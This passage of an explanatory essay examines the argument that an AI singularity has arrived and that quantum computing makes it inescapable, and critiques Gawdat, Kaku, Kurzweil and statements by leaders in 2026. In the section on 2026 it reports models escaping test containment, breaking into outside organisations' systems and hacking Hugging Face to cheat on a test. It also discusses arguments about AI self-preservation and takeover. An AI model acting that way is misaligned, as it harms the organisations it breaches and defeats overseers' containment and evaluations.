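# The Claim That an AI Singularity Is Imminent and That Quantum Computing Makes It Inescapable

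## What singularity, general AI and quantum computing mean

According to the no-escape claim, a popular argument about artificial intelligence (AI), machines will soon be able to do any mental work a person can do, quantum computers will multiply the machines' power, and nobody will be able to stop or control the result.

The claim combines ideas from different decades and fields. Much of the confusion around it comes from terms with more than one meaning, especially "singularity", followed closely by "general AI".

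### General AI, superintelligence and the explosion

Artificial general intelligence (AGI, or general AI) is AI that can do essentially any mental task about as well as a capable person. A chess program that beats every grandmaster is not AGI, because it can do nothing else. Writers differ on how capable the person should be, and on which tasks. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* (2026) describes AGI as human-level reasoning in any discipline. The psychologist Gary Marcus, whom the article quotes, sets a much higher standard, which almost no human would meet. He and the AI researcher Miles Brundage drew up ten tasks, including writing Oscar-calibre screenplays and making Nobel-calibre discoveries, and Marcus wants a system to do them at least as well as the best human experts. That difference alone could easily shift an AI timeline (a forecast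 of when a defined level of AI will arrive) by years.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in practically every field of thought. In the usual account, AGI leads to superintelligence through recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces its more capable successors. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* breaks this into three feedback loops: AI can improve AI software, improve chip technology, or expand chip production. The software loop is the fastest, since its main delay is the time it takes to train a new model. Expanding chip production is slow because it requires building new factories.

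If the loops are strong enough, they cause an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise to superintelligence. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) describe it as human-level AI leading, fairly rapidly, to systems far more capable than biological humanity as a whole.

None of this follows from AGI by definition. Suppose a company built a system exactly as good as its own researchers and ran thousands of copies. If each further improvement took more work than the one before, or if every experiment had to wait for scarce chips, progress might speed up for a while but stay slow enough for people to follow. Superintelligence might then take decades, or never come. A system that was superb at AI research and mediocre at everything else might also set off an explosion before anyone had built AGI.

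Writers on technology borrowed the word "singularity" from mathematics and physics. In mathematics it is a point where a function has no defined value, as with 1/*x* at *x* = 0, where the values on either side grow beyond any limit. In physics it is the centre of a black hole, where the known laws break down. In writing about technology, the word has at least three senses. Some writers mean that AI-driven change becomes too fast or too strange for people to predict or follow. Others mean runaway self-improvement, which makes the singularity the same thing as the intelligence explosion. Others mean a merger of humans and machines.

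The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) grouped the views slightly differently, into three schools he named accelerating change, the event horizon and the intelligence explosion. "Event horizon" is his label for the unpredictability view. Accelerating change is the view that advances in technology speed up further advances, and its strong form holds that this progress follows curves smooth enough to forecast from. People often combine these two views, using a smooth curve to date the singularity and then saying that nobody can predict what comes after it. Both claims can be true, since one can know when something will happen without knowing what it will do, but each needs its own evidence.

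Jon Crowcroft, a professor of communications systems at Cambridge, told Live Science that people hyping AI deliberately conflate the singularity with AGI and with uploading human minds into computers.

### Von Neumann, Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

The word "singularity" first appears in connection with technological change in *John von Neumann*, an obituary by the mathematician Stanisław Ulam (1958). Von Neumann, a friend of Ulam's who had died the year before, had worked on the theory of computing, among many other subjects. Ulam recalled a conversation between them about how technology kept speeding up and changing the way people live, as if history were approaching "some essential singularity", after which life could not continue in its familiar form. The passage is a single sentence in Ulam's own words. It doesn't mention thinking machines or give a date, and it leaves unclear which of the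 two men used the word. Later writers have made the attribution more definite. *The Singularity Is Near*, by the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005), puts most of the sentence in quotation marks as something von Neumann said.

The argument about machines comes from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had broken German codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War. Good (1959) already outlined it in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, arguing that a good enough machine could design a better one, that an "explosion" would follow, and that it would end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race. Good thought the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

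The famous version came six years later in Good's (1965) *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could do the same, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good also thought the step up from human level would be short. If engineers could build a machine of ordinary intelligence at all, he considered it "fairly probable" that twice the money would buy an ultraintelligent one, though he gave no calculation for this.

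Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People often leave out this condition when they quote him, as the documentary film-maker James Barrat complains in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. Kurzweil, for example, uses the quotation in an epigraph with a full stop where Good had a comma. The omission changes the meaning, because Good made the happy outcome depend on controlling the machine, and he did not claim to know how to do that.

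He was also unsure whether such a machine would help or harm humanity. He opens the 1965 paper by saying that human survival depends on building one early. A few pages later, he puts its value at a million times that of the economist John Maynard Keynes, then adds that the value might be negative. In a 1998 biographical note, which Barrat obtained from Good's former assistant, Good wrote that he now suspected "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would make a machine takeover impossible to prevent.

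Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, applied the word "singularity" to Good's machine. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) told a symposium sponsored by NASA that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He knew that AI enthusiasts had been making such predictions for thirty years, so he also gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. As of December 2026, the thirty years have passed, but his range of dates runs to 2030. He thought superhuman intelligence could also come from computer networks that "wake up", very close links between people and computers, or biological improvements to the human brain.

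Vinge describes the singularity as a point where "our models must be discarded". He argues for it by analogy. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, whereas humans can try out possibilities in their heads, thousands of times faster. Machines that did this far faster still would be as great a break from the human past as humans were from the animals. Vinge also noted that von Neumann seemed to have been thinking of ordinary technical progress, whereas he himself considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity.

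Vinge made much of the no-escape argument without relying on quantum computers. He argued that if the singularity can happen, it will, because every advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that a law against it would only ensure that somebody else got there first. He also thought confinement would fail, because a machine that thinks a million times faster than its captors would eventually persuade them to release it. But he accepted that the singularity might never happen. He described a future in which single neurons turn out to compute far more than most researchers believed, leaving the hardware of the day up to ten billion times too weak, and chips stop improving before machines can catch up. Even if the singularity could happen, he thought humans had some influence over it. He compared it to an avalanche, which small things set off, and held that people were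 free to choose the starting conditions, though it was hard to identify the right ones.

Kurzweil popularized the idea and changed its meaning. In his 2005 book, the singularity is a future period of technological change so rapid and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life, ending in a merger that leaves no distinction between human and machine. He predicted that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, which requires a machine to converse by text so well that judges cannot tell it from a person. He predicted that the singularity would come in 2045.

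That later date rests on a calculation about hardware, which AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs. Kurzweil estimated that all living human brains together perform about 10²⁶ computations per second, and he expected a thousand dollars to buy that much computing by the mid-2040s. If people then spent a trillion dollars a year on computing, each year's new machines would have a billion times the capacity of all human brains. AI Impacts could find no reason for choosing a billion as the threshold. By the same arithmetic, each year's new hardware would match all human brains from the early 2030s, but Kurzweil did not count that as a singularity. He made a separate argument about software, that brain scanning is improving exponentially and will show engineers how intelligence works.

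Kurzweil kept both dates in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024). He expects tiny machines to connect the brain to extra layers of artificial neurons in the cloud, expanding human minds millions of times over by 2045. He uses "singularity" as a metaphor for a change that present-day minds cannot comprehend, and says growth rates will stay finite. He expects people to improve their own minds quickly enough to adapt. Good and Vinge describe nearly the reverse, with machines leaving humanity behind. Kurzweil does warn that survival is in question if people handle the transition badly, but anyone who cites his 2045 date to support the no-escape claim ignores his conclusion that people would be able to adapt.

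According to Live Science, researchers have reported for years that AI passes the Turing test, the milestone Kurzweil predicted for 2029. The neuroscientist Anil Seth told the magazine that the test measures human gullibility more than machine intelligence. Kurzweil has a bet on the 2029 date with the entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, under rules they made much harder than the usual ones.

### What a quantum computer is

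Quantum computing comes out of physics, and the singularity idea took shape largely without it. An ordinary computer stores information in bits, each of which is either 0 or 1. A quantum computer uses qubits. A qubit is a physical system with two basic states, such as two energy levels of an atom, and until someone measures it, it can be in a weighted combination of both. Physicists write the combination as

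α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, with |α|² + |β|² = 1.

The weights α and β are amplitudes. Measuring the qubit gives 0 with probability |α|² and 1 with probability |β|². The measurement destroys the combination and leaves the qubit in the state that matches the result.

A qubit differs from a tossed coin because its amplitudes, unlike probabilities, can be negative and so can cancel. When a qubit in state 0 goes through a standard operation called the Hadamard gate, both states get the amplitude 1/√2. Measuring the qubit now would give 0 or 1 with equal probability. If the gate is instead applied again before any measurement, the two contributions to state 1 are +½ and −½, which cancel. The contributions to state 0 add up to 1, so the qubit always gives 0, whereas a second coin toss would be as random as the first. This effect is called interference, and quantum algorithms depend on it. Their designers arrange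 the steps so that the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel and those of right answers build up.

Describing *n* qubits together takes one amplitude for every possible string of *n* 0s and 1s, or 2ⁿ amplitudes. For fifty qubits that is about a thousand trillion. Much of the excitement about quantum computing comes from this number, but it misleads people, because measuring fifty qubits yields only fifty ordinary bits and the rest of the information is lost.

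Qubits are also fragile. Heat, vibration or electromagnetic noise disturbs them, and the errors accumulate over a long calculation. Engineers protect the information in one qubit by spreading it over many physical qubits, because quantum mechanics forbids copying an unknown state. They then repeatedly check whether groups of these qubits are still consistent with each other, which exposes errors without revealing the stored value. This helps only if the hardware's error rate is below a certain threshold. Above it, the additional qubits introduce more errors than the checks remove. A machine that corrects its own errors well enough to run long calculations is called a fault-tolerant quantum computer.

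A quantum computer would still be a special-purpose machine, not a faster version of an ordinary computer. For certain problems, such as factoring large numbers and simulating molecules, quantum algorithms need far fewer steps than the best known methods for ordinary computers. The factor by which the number of steps shrinks is called the quantum speed-up. Most of what computers do gets no useful speed-up. Much of today's encryption relies on factoring being hard, so cryptographers have designed post-quantum cryptography, which consists of encryption and digital signatures that run on ordinary computers and are meant to withstand a quantum attack.

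### What AI can do in December 2026

Knowledge of AI from 2024 is now out of date. The leading systems now work as agents that, given a goal, write and run programs, use websites and carry out many steps with little supervision. They write most of the code at leading AI companies and have solved famous open problems in mathematics. Live Science reports that a project by Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in software. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude had got out of a closed test environment and broken into the systems of several outside organisations, and an unreleased model from its rival OpenAI had done something similar. Their abilities remain uneven. Seth rates the models as very good at coding and mathematical proof but much weaker at common sense and at acting in the physical world. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company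 xAI, has cited the break-ins and the mathematics as reasons to say that the singularity may already have arrived.

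## The argument that the singularity is here and cannot be escaped

Musk's suggestion that the singularity may already have arrived is only one part of the no-escape claim. Few people who make the whole claim set it out in order. In its strongest form it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. AGI is here, or a few years off.
2. It will quickly improve itself into superintelligence.
3. Quantum computing will remove the limits on its power and break the codes that protect people's money, secrets and machines.
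4. Nobody can stop the development, because anyone who holds back loses to a rival, and nobody can control the result, because it will be smarter than its keepers.
5. So the outcome is fixed.

Premise 2 normally starts from premise 1. Premise 4 contains two claims. The first, that nobody can stop the development, depends on competition and could be true even if AI never got far beyond human level. The second, that nobody can control the result, relies on premise 2, because the machine is expected to outthink whoever guards it. Premise 3 strengthens premises 2 and 4, since more computing power would speed up the rise described in premise 2, and broken codes would weaken the defences that are expected to fail in premise 4.

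Without premise 3, the argument is weaker but has the same structure. Good and Vinge made it without appealing to quantum computers, and people still do. A 2026 commentary in Fair Observer predicts that human intelligence will stand still while AI grows like the grains of wheat in the chessboard fable, doubling on every square. It says the superior intelligence may at some point want to pursue its own ends, and then "humanity would be doomed". It also says that American companies racing each other and China have no time to think about this, and that they spend heavily to keep Congress from slowing them down. These claims cover premises 1, 2 and 4, and the conclusion.

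Bauschard (2026), in *We Are Already Entering the Singularity*, makes a more careful case for the first two premises. Bauschard argues that AI now produces new knowledge and that some of it goes into building better AI. For example, an OpenAI proof lowered the theoretical amount of computation needed to multiply matrices, the basic operation that modern AI runs on. The essay also discusses codebreaking, but with AI agents and ordinary chips rather than quantum computers. An Anthropic engineer used Claude to factor a 270-digit number from a well-known set of encryption challenges, on up to 2,048 idle graphics processors over ten days. Bauschard adds that this doesn't threaten the longer keys that protect banking and web traffic.

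### Mo Gawdat's *Scary Smart*

The fullest popular version of the argument, including quantum computing, is *Scary Smart* (2021) by Mo Gawdat, an engineer and former chief business officer of Google X, Google's laboratory for experimental projects. Gawdat organizes the book around three "inevitables", which Bjorn's review of the book lists: AI will happen, it will become smarter than people, and bad things will happen, at least in the short term. The review from the IET, a British engineering institution, summarizes the book as saying that AI is coming, that you can't stop it, and that it will be smarter than humans.

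According to the book-summary publisher Shortform, Gawdat argues that two intertwined developments, AGI and quantum computing, will cause machines to overtake people, perhaps as soon as 2029. He expects quantum computers to handle problems too complex for ordinary ones, including creating AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence, and to take that AI to billions of times the human level. An interview with Gawdat in Thought Economics opens with the prediction that AI will be a billion times more intelligent than humans by 2049. The IET review picks out a comparison of AI to Einstein and people to flies.

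The billion figure comes from repeated doubling. Gawdat told Thought Economics that people fail to grasp exponential growth, and asked readers to imagine the power of AI doubling every year until it is out of reach. If machines matched people in 2029 and then doubled yearly, they would be about a million times smarter by 2049, since 2²⁰ is roughly a million. Reaching a billion by then would take about thirty doublings, or one every eight months. It is also unclear what would be doubling. Engineers can count chips or calculations per second, but the billion has no unit, since Gawdat says in the same interview that "we don't really know what intelligence is".

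Gawdat starts his case for quantum computing with Sycamore, a Google quantum chip. He says it took 200 seconds to solve a problem that would have taken the fastest ordinary computer around 10,000 years. Training an AI to recognise cats in videos can take weeks or months, and he suggests that with a quantum computer it "might take a microsecond". He says a regulator would need five years to notice such a change and ten more years of meetings to discuss it. But Google picked Sycamore's problem because it suited a quantum chip, and Gawdat names no quantum algorithm that would train an AI that fast.

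Gawdat's argument that nobody can stop AI development does not depend on quantum computers. He calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other side does, so both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Suppose the United States and China would each prefer that neither built superintelligence. The United States would still build it, to avoid falling behind if China does and to gain a lead if China does not. China reasons the same way, so they end up in a race that neither wanted. Gawdat says the same of Google and Facebook. He thinks a treaty is impossible because it would leave the most powerful tool on the planet to whoever ignored it, such as a drug cartel that kidnapped a few scientists. However, the dilemma depends on what each side expects to gain. A government that thought superintelligence would destroy its builder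 too would have no reason to race for it.

Gawdat says that "we cannot control them because they are smarter", and that the smartest hacker in the room always finds a way through the defences. Shortform gives two further reasons from the book: developers do not write an AI's behaviour line by line, because the system learns it from data, and they cannot untangle how it reaches its decisions. Gawdat also expects intelligent machines to want to preserve themselves, gather resources and have more creative freedom, as people do.

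Gawdat still doesn't think the outcome is fixed. He thinks AI will learn its values by observing what people write, share and do, much as children learn from their parents. In his view, it will learn greed and conflict if people show it those, but may come to care about people if they show it love and compassion. He told Thought Economics that AI is a sentient being that people must appeal to rather than control, and that the task is to raise "good children" who will look after their parents. According to Shortform, he advises people to use AI on problems such as hunger and climate change, spend less time on social media, ignore its suggested content, and object publicly to AI that spies on people or discriminates.

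So premise 5 does not follow from the other four, because people might still be able to influence something they cannot control, as parents can with a teenager. The outcome would be fixed only under a stronger premise 4, that nothing people do beforehand affects how the machines behave, which Gawdat denies.

It is unclear whether his remedy would work. He considers an agreement between governments hopeless, yet he asks for a change of heart from a large part of humanity. In his defence, a ban fails if a single determined party breaks it, whereas good examples might help in proportion to their number. But he offers no evidence that a superintelligence would keep caring about the people who set them.

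### The announcements of 2026

According to the IET review, Gawdat predicts that the singularity will arrive in the middle of this century. In 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies said that it had begun or nearly begun.

Musk made the claim first, writing in January that "we have entered the Singularity" and that "2026 is the year of the Singularity" (Electrek, 2026). In a podcast that month he described it as "a point of no return, similar to an event horizon", credited better algorithms, chips and data, and said he expected an era of extraordinary abundance (LaPresse, 2026). On 31 January he made a weaker claim, writing "Just the very early stages of the singularity" about Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post messages to one another (Fortune, 2026). By late July he had returned to the stronger claim, saying that AI was "already superhuman at many things" and that "We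 are in the Singularity", as quoted in Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). His record on dates is poor. Electrek points out that in 2024 he predicted AGI by 2025, then moved the date to 2026 when it didn't arrive.

Demis Hassabis, who was then running Google DeepMind, used a gentler image when he closed the keynote of Google's annual developer conference on 19 May. He said that AGI was "on the horizon" and that he thought people would look back and realise that "we were standing in the foothills of the singularity" (transcribed in Reece, 2026). A few hours later he told Albergotti (2026), in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about 'singularity'*, that the word "means the era that we're in", because AI agents and coding had started to work properly and parts of science and mathematics were speeding up. This is a much weaker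 sense than Vinge's or Kurzweil's. Hassabis also did not say that nobody could do anything about it. When he used the line again in a talk reported by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) in June, he called for "smart regulation" that could keep up with the technology.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said "We are now, like, in the singularity" on the *Relentless* podcast on 25 July, according to Asia Times. He said he had been waiting for it his whole life and expected it to be "hugely positive". The remark drew a lot of attention, though he had made nearly the same claim a year earlier, when he opened his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* with "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." The rest of the essay is calmer. Altman wrote that the singularity "happens bit by bit", that each wonder soon becomes routine, and that people in the 2030s will still love their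 families and swim in lakes. He called scientists' use of AI to do AI research a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", and distinguished it from a system that rewrites its own code without help.

Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, calls Altman's essay self-contradictory and complains that it never defines its main term. The opening does seem to conflict with the rest, since an event horizon is a definite boundary and Altman also describes progress as one smooth curve. A comparison by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, might reconcile them. Someone falling into a black hole crosses the horizon and is permanently cut off from the rest of the universe, while everything around them seems the same as before. But if crossing feels like nothing, then feeling that one has crossed is not evidence of having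 done so. Anil Seth made a similar point to Live Science. An exponential curve looks steep ahead and flat behind from every point on it, so people's sense of being at a turning point is no evidence of where they are. Altman uses the same image in his essay to reassure readers.

None of the three men based his statement on quantum computing. Musk listed algorithms, chips and data, and Hassabis talked about agents, coding and science. The nearest thing in Altman's essay is a hope that AI research might discover "new computing substrates", meaning new kinds of hardware to run on. None of them said that the outcome was fixed, either. They offered support for premise 1 and the beginnings of premise 2, and even that is incomplete. Axios reported in August that people still chose the research goals, checked the results and oversaw the computing that frontier models need. All three men also lead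 companies that sell AI, and Jon Crowcroft told Live Science that Musk and the people at OpenAI and Anthropic were talking nonsense to keep the hype going.

People who think the singularity has begun also cite an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on a test. Crowcroft saw no evidence of superintelligence and blamed "incompetence on both sides". He told Live Science that engineers isolate software all the time, and that he and his colleagues had designed such a system for confidential British health data. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports a different objection from Brian Jackson, a research director at the advisory firm Info-Tech, who said the models were pursuing a task that people had assigned and that OpenAI could still shut them down.

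These replies deal well with the idea that the machine had woken up, but they are less reassuring about control. If Crowcroft is right that OpenAI has very little network expertise, a system could escape without being superintelligent. Gawdat had complained in his interview that no developer "boxes" its machines. By 2026 OpenAI did have such containment, but it failed.

### What "no escape" can mean

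The phrase "no escape" covers at least three claims, any one of which can be true without the others: that people cannot prevent superintelligence, that they cannot control it once it exists, and that they cannot hide from it.

Gawdat's own examples show that people can control a technology even if nobody stops it. Humanity was not ready for the internet or the smartphone, he says, and nobody stopped them, but people managed to master them because the machines did what their programmers wrote. He believes AI will be different, and he may be right, but he needs a separate argument for that. It is also possible that nobody could control a machine once it was running, and governments might agree never to build it for that reason.

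Altman expects many people to go on living in much the same way while others "plug in", which implies that a person can hide from the change. For some people that is too hopeful. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he could picture self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate day and night. If that happens, he may lose his job whether or not he ever uses AI himself. Quantum codebreaking could also make it harder to hide in a more literal sense, by exposing messages and records that people had believed were private.

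Theusch also gave an example of how the meanings run together in ordinary speech. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he said in the Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), and then added, "It's going to evolve." He moved from a remark about one truck driver, who has no control over the tax code either, to one about everybody. That one person cannot change the course of AI does not mean that a government, or several acting together, cannot. In the same article, Kelly Opp of Albuquerque said that "once you get that ball rolling, it progresses fast on its own". She believes in the momentum as much as Theusch does, but the speed doesn't bother her.

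Musk's phrase "point of no return" implies that the change is also irreversible. But an irreversible change can still be avoided before it happens, just as a person walking toward a cliff can stop before the edge. The claim that escape is impossible therefore depends heavily on whether Musk is right about the date.

Saying that the singularity is unpredictable is also in tension with saying that it will end badly, and the Fair Observer commentary says both. It warns that change can become unpredictable once AI passes the threshold, then says that AI will probably finish off the human species if war or climate change does not. A forecaster can say that people will lose control and that nobody knows what will follow, but predicting extinction requires a further reason to expect that the machines will cause it, deliberately or by accident.

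### How many people share the fear

Most adults in the United States now worry about AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, while 25% had little or no concern. Slightly more than half of the concerned group were very concerned. The idea that AI is uncontrollable was already common before the events of 2026. Futurism's *The Average Person Is Far More Scared of AI Than Excited* reports an August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 67% expected AI to have consequences beyond human control.

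More Americans see a risk that AI will destroy humanity than think it almost certain. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports a Politico poll of 2,064 adults in mid-September 2026, in which 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk, and 26% saw a moderate one. Roughly one in six therefore holds something close to premise 5. When Quinnipiac University Poll asked people to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% about autonomous AI agents.

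Most people also want something done about AI, which would make little sense if they thought the outcome was fixed. In the AP-NORC poll of October 2026, reported by the Los Angeles Times, 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development.

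Support for stopping AI depends on how the question is worded. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that very few Americans wanted to stop AI completely, partly because most thought the country had to stay ahead of China. Yet in the Quinnipiac University Poll, 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% preferred to slow down. In the Politico poll, 48% chose a pause. By then Altman and Musk, who had both declared in July that the singularity was under way, were also saying it was time to pace AI development, according to The Blaze.

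Many people lack confidence in those who would have to act. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and about four in ten in the AP-NORC poll trusted neither major party to handle AI. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah who uses AI to prepare her classes, told the Associated Press that "we need to try to do something". She did not expect much from Washington, where she thought politicians of both parties were just sitting there.

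## Why quantum computing is linked to the singularity

People who link quantum computing to the singularity, as Gawdat does, have several reasons and seldom distinguish between them, though someone could accept any one and reject the rest. One is the fear that quantum computers will break codes. The others concern intelligence itself: that ordinary chips have little room left to improve, that a quantum computer tries every answer at once, that the human mind is a quantum system, and that AI and quantum computers will speed up each other's progress.

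### The end of the silicon chip

Forecasts of a singularity often depend on steady growth in computing power, as Kurzweil's forecast of 2045 does. For decades that growth followed Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Transistors are the switches that process bits. Engineers fit more of them on a chip by making them smaller, but a transistor cannot be smaller than an atom.

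The physicist Michio Kaku draws the strongest conclusion from this. In Vieira's interview *Michio Kaku*, he said that the golden age of silicon was gradually ending. His publisher, Penguin Random House, advertises his bestseller *Quantum Supremacy* (2023) with the warning that as transistors approach the size of atoms, growth in computing power "inevitably collapses". On this view, only a machine that calculates with atoms themselves can sustain that growth.

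Researchers who discuss the link sometimes trace it to two essays, one by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and one by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. Neither essay gives quantum hardware much weight.

Bostrom (1998) made the case in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* that superhuman AI would arrive in the first third of this century. He estimated that a brain performs roughly 10¹⁷ operations per second, based on about 10¹¹ neurons, each with some 5,000 connections carrying 100 signals a second of five bits each. The roboticist Hans Moravec had estimated 10¹⁴ from the computing needed to copy the work of the retina. The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second. If speeds doubled every twelve to eighteen months, machines would reach the lower estimate between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024.

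Bostrom did not trust Moore's law to hold for more than about fifteen years, and he expected the silicon technology of the day to reach its physical limit around 2007. But he listed many ways hardware could keep improving, including finer etching, multilayer chips, new materials and large numbers of processors working in parallel. He also listed "quantum transistors", which are switches that use a quantum effect to handle ordinary bits. He mentioned quantum computing itself only briefly, in a note that lists "maybe quantum computing" as something to consider in the longer term.

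In *Artificial General Intelligence and the Future of Humanity*, Goertzel (2013) lists technologies he expects the singularity to involve, including new computing hardware, "maybe quantum computing", and robotics. But quantum computing is not among his five reasons why AGI may arrive soon, which are powerful computers and networks, better algorithms, mature robots and virtual worlds, progress in cognitive science, and the internet as a tool for collaboration. He also suggests that AGI may be achievable on 2013 hardware.

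Ordinary chips have since far exceeded both of Bostrom's figures. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates in *Trends in AI* (2026) that the largest known AI data centre has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, Nvidia chips that each perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at their peak. That gives a total of more than 10²¹ operations a second, about ten thousand times Bostrom's higher estimate for a brain. The comparison is crude because nobody knows how to convert the activity of neurons into chip operations. Still, anyone who thinks AGI needs more computing power than silicon can supply has to assume that Bostrom's estimate was far too low.

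The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023. Since 2024 it has grown more slowly, by about 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between two generations of chips.

Moore's law can fail while this growth continues, because the two measure different things. Bostrom had already proposed reading the law as being about computing power per dollar, since engineers might add power without shrinking transistors. That is roughly what happened. According to Epoch AI's *chip performance per dollar*, average performance per dollar spent on AI chips has grown about 49% a year since 2023. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016, after adjusting for inflation, and delivers around 200 times the performance. These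 performance figures are peak values from specification sheets, and real programs often get less.

If computing power grows 2.5-fold a year and each dollar buys 1.49 times as much computing each year, the remaining factor of about 1.7 comes from buyers spending more. The split is approximate because the two estimates cover slightly different years, but it suggests that higher spending contributes at least as much as better chips. Spending could be the weaker part of the trend, because the cost of training leading models rises about 3.5-fold a year. No company can keep that up indefinitely, although Epoch AI thinks current trends can last through 2030.

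Kaku may be right about the limits of transistors but wrong that quantum computers would take over from them. If ordinary chips did stall, a quantum computer could take over only if it sped up the calculations that AI needs, which are mostly multiplications of very large tables of numbers. A quantum computer that was good only at simulating molecules would not keep AI's computing power growing, however many qubits it had.

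### Trying every answer at once

The title of Kaku's book is a technical term for the point at which a quantum computer does something no ordinary computer can do in a reasonable time. Kaku explains how this is possible by imagining a mouse in a maze. He writes that an ordinary computer has to examine the mouse's possible paths one after another, whereas a quantum computer "simultaneously analyzes all possible paths at the same time".

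If a quantum computer could examine every possible answer at once, its link to the singularity would be direct. Designing a better AI is partly a search through possible designs, and such a machine might find the best one in a single step. Whatever slows recursive self-improvement today would largely disappear.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Book Review*, calls this the "Misconception of Misconceptions". Kaku leaves out the central difficulty, that a measurement gives only one random outcome. Kaku also writes that quantum computers can solve problems that ordinary ones could not solve even with infinite time. Aaronson replies that an ordinary computer can calculate anything a quantum computer can by keeping track of all 2ⁿ amplitudes, though it may need exponentially longer.

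Kaku repeats, and Gawdat relies on, the claim that an ordinary computer would need 10,000 years to match Sycamore. Aaronson also objects to this figure. Other researchers soon found much faster methods for ordinary computers, although Aaronson thinks Sycamore keeps some advantage, depending on how it is measured.

Aaronson finds it plausible, as Kaku hopes, that simulating quantum systems will speed up biochemistry and the search for better superconductors, but he regards the claims about optimization and machine learning as "almost entirely wishful thinking". The singularity argument depends on those claims about optimization and machine learning. Shaastra's *quantum hyperbole*, another critical review, criticizes Kaku for spending most of each chapter on a grand problem such as pandemics and bringing in quantum computing near the end as a "magic bullet". Other reviewers were kinder, including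 one in *Science*, quoted by the publisher, who praised the book for correcting common misconceptions.

Some of the grandest language about quantum computing has come from people who build the machines. In December 2024, Hartmut Neven, who founded Google's quantum laboratory, announced a new chip in *Meet Willow, our state-of-the-art quantum chip*. He wrote that Willow had done in under five minutes a calculation that would take one of the fastest supercomputers 10²⁵ years, and that this "lends credence to the notion that quantum computation occurs in many parallel universes". The physicist David Deutsch had argued for this idea decades earlier. He reasoned that if a few dozen particles can do more work than the visible universe has time for, the work must be happening somewhere else.

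In *The Google Willow thing*, Aaronson answered that the experiment added nothing new to the debate physicists have had since the 1920s about what the predictions of quantum mechanics mean for reality. It confirmed those predictions again. The idea of parallel universes also wouldn't make the machine more powerful. People who believe in them expect the same output from the chip as people who don't, and both can read only one answer from it.

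Neven also wrote that quantum processors were "peeling away at a double exponential rate" from ordinary computers. This is Neven's law, which began as an observation inside Google and which he made public at a company symposium in 2019. It combines two trends. Engineers improve the chips exponentially, and the difficulty of simulating a chip grows exponentially with its number of qubits. If the number of usable qubits doubles at regular intervals, then after *t* intervals there are 2ᵗ of them, and an ordinary computer that simulates them by brute force has to track

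2^(2ᵗ) amplitudes.

That gives 2, 4, 16, 256 and 65,536 in the first five steps, and more than four billion in the sixth. Ordinary exponential growth is much slower, which helps explain why the law appeals to people who expect a singularity.

But this rapid growth is in the computation needed to simulate the chip. A system can be hard to simulate without being useful for designing an AI. No supercomputer could simulate every molecule in a pan of boiling water, for example. Willow's record came from random circuit sampling, in which the chip applies a random series of operations to its qubits and outputs strings of 0s and 1s. Neven acknowledges in the same post that the task has no known real-world application. As for the engineering half of the law, the number of working qubits took five years to roughly double, from 53 in Sycamore in 2019 to 105 in Willow in 2024, although the qubits also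 became much better.

### Are minds quantum?

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose gave a different reason to think that ordinary computers will never be enough in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), and developed it with the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff in the 1990s. The idea has long circulated among people interested in the singularity. Hameroff spoke at the 2009 Singularity Summit, and according to Discover, the programme also included Goertzel and a talk on quantum computing.

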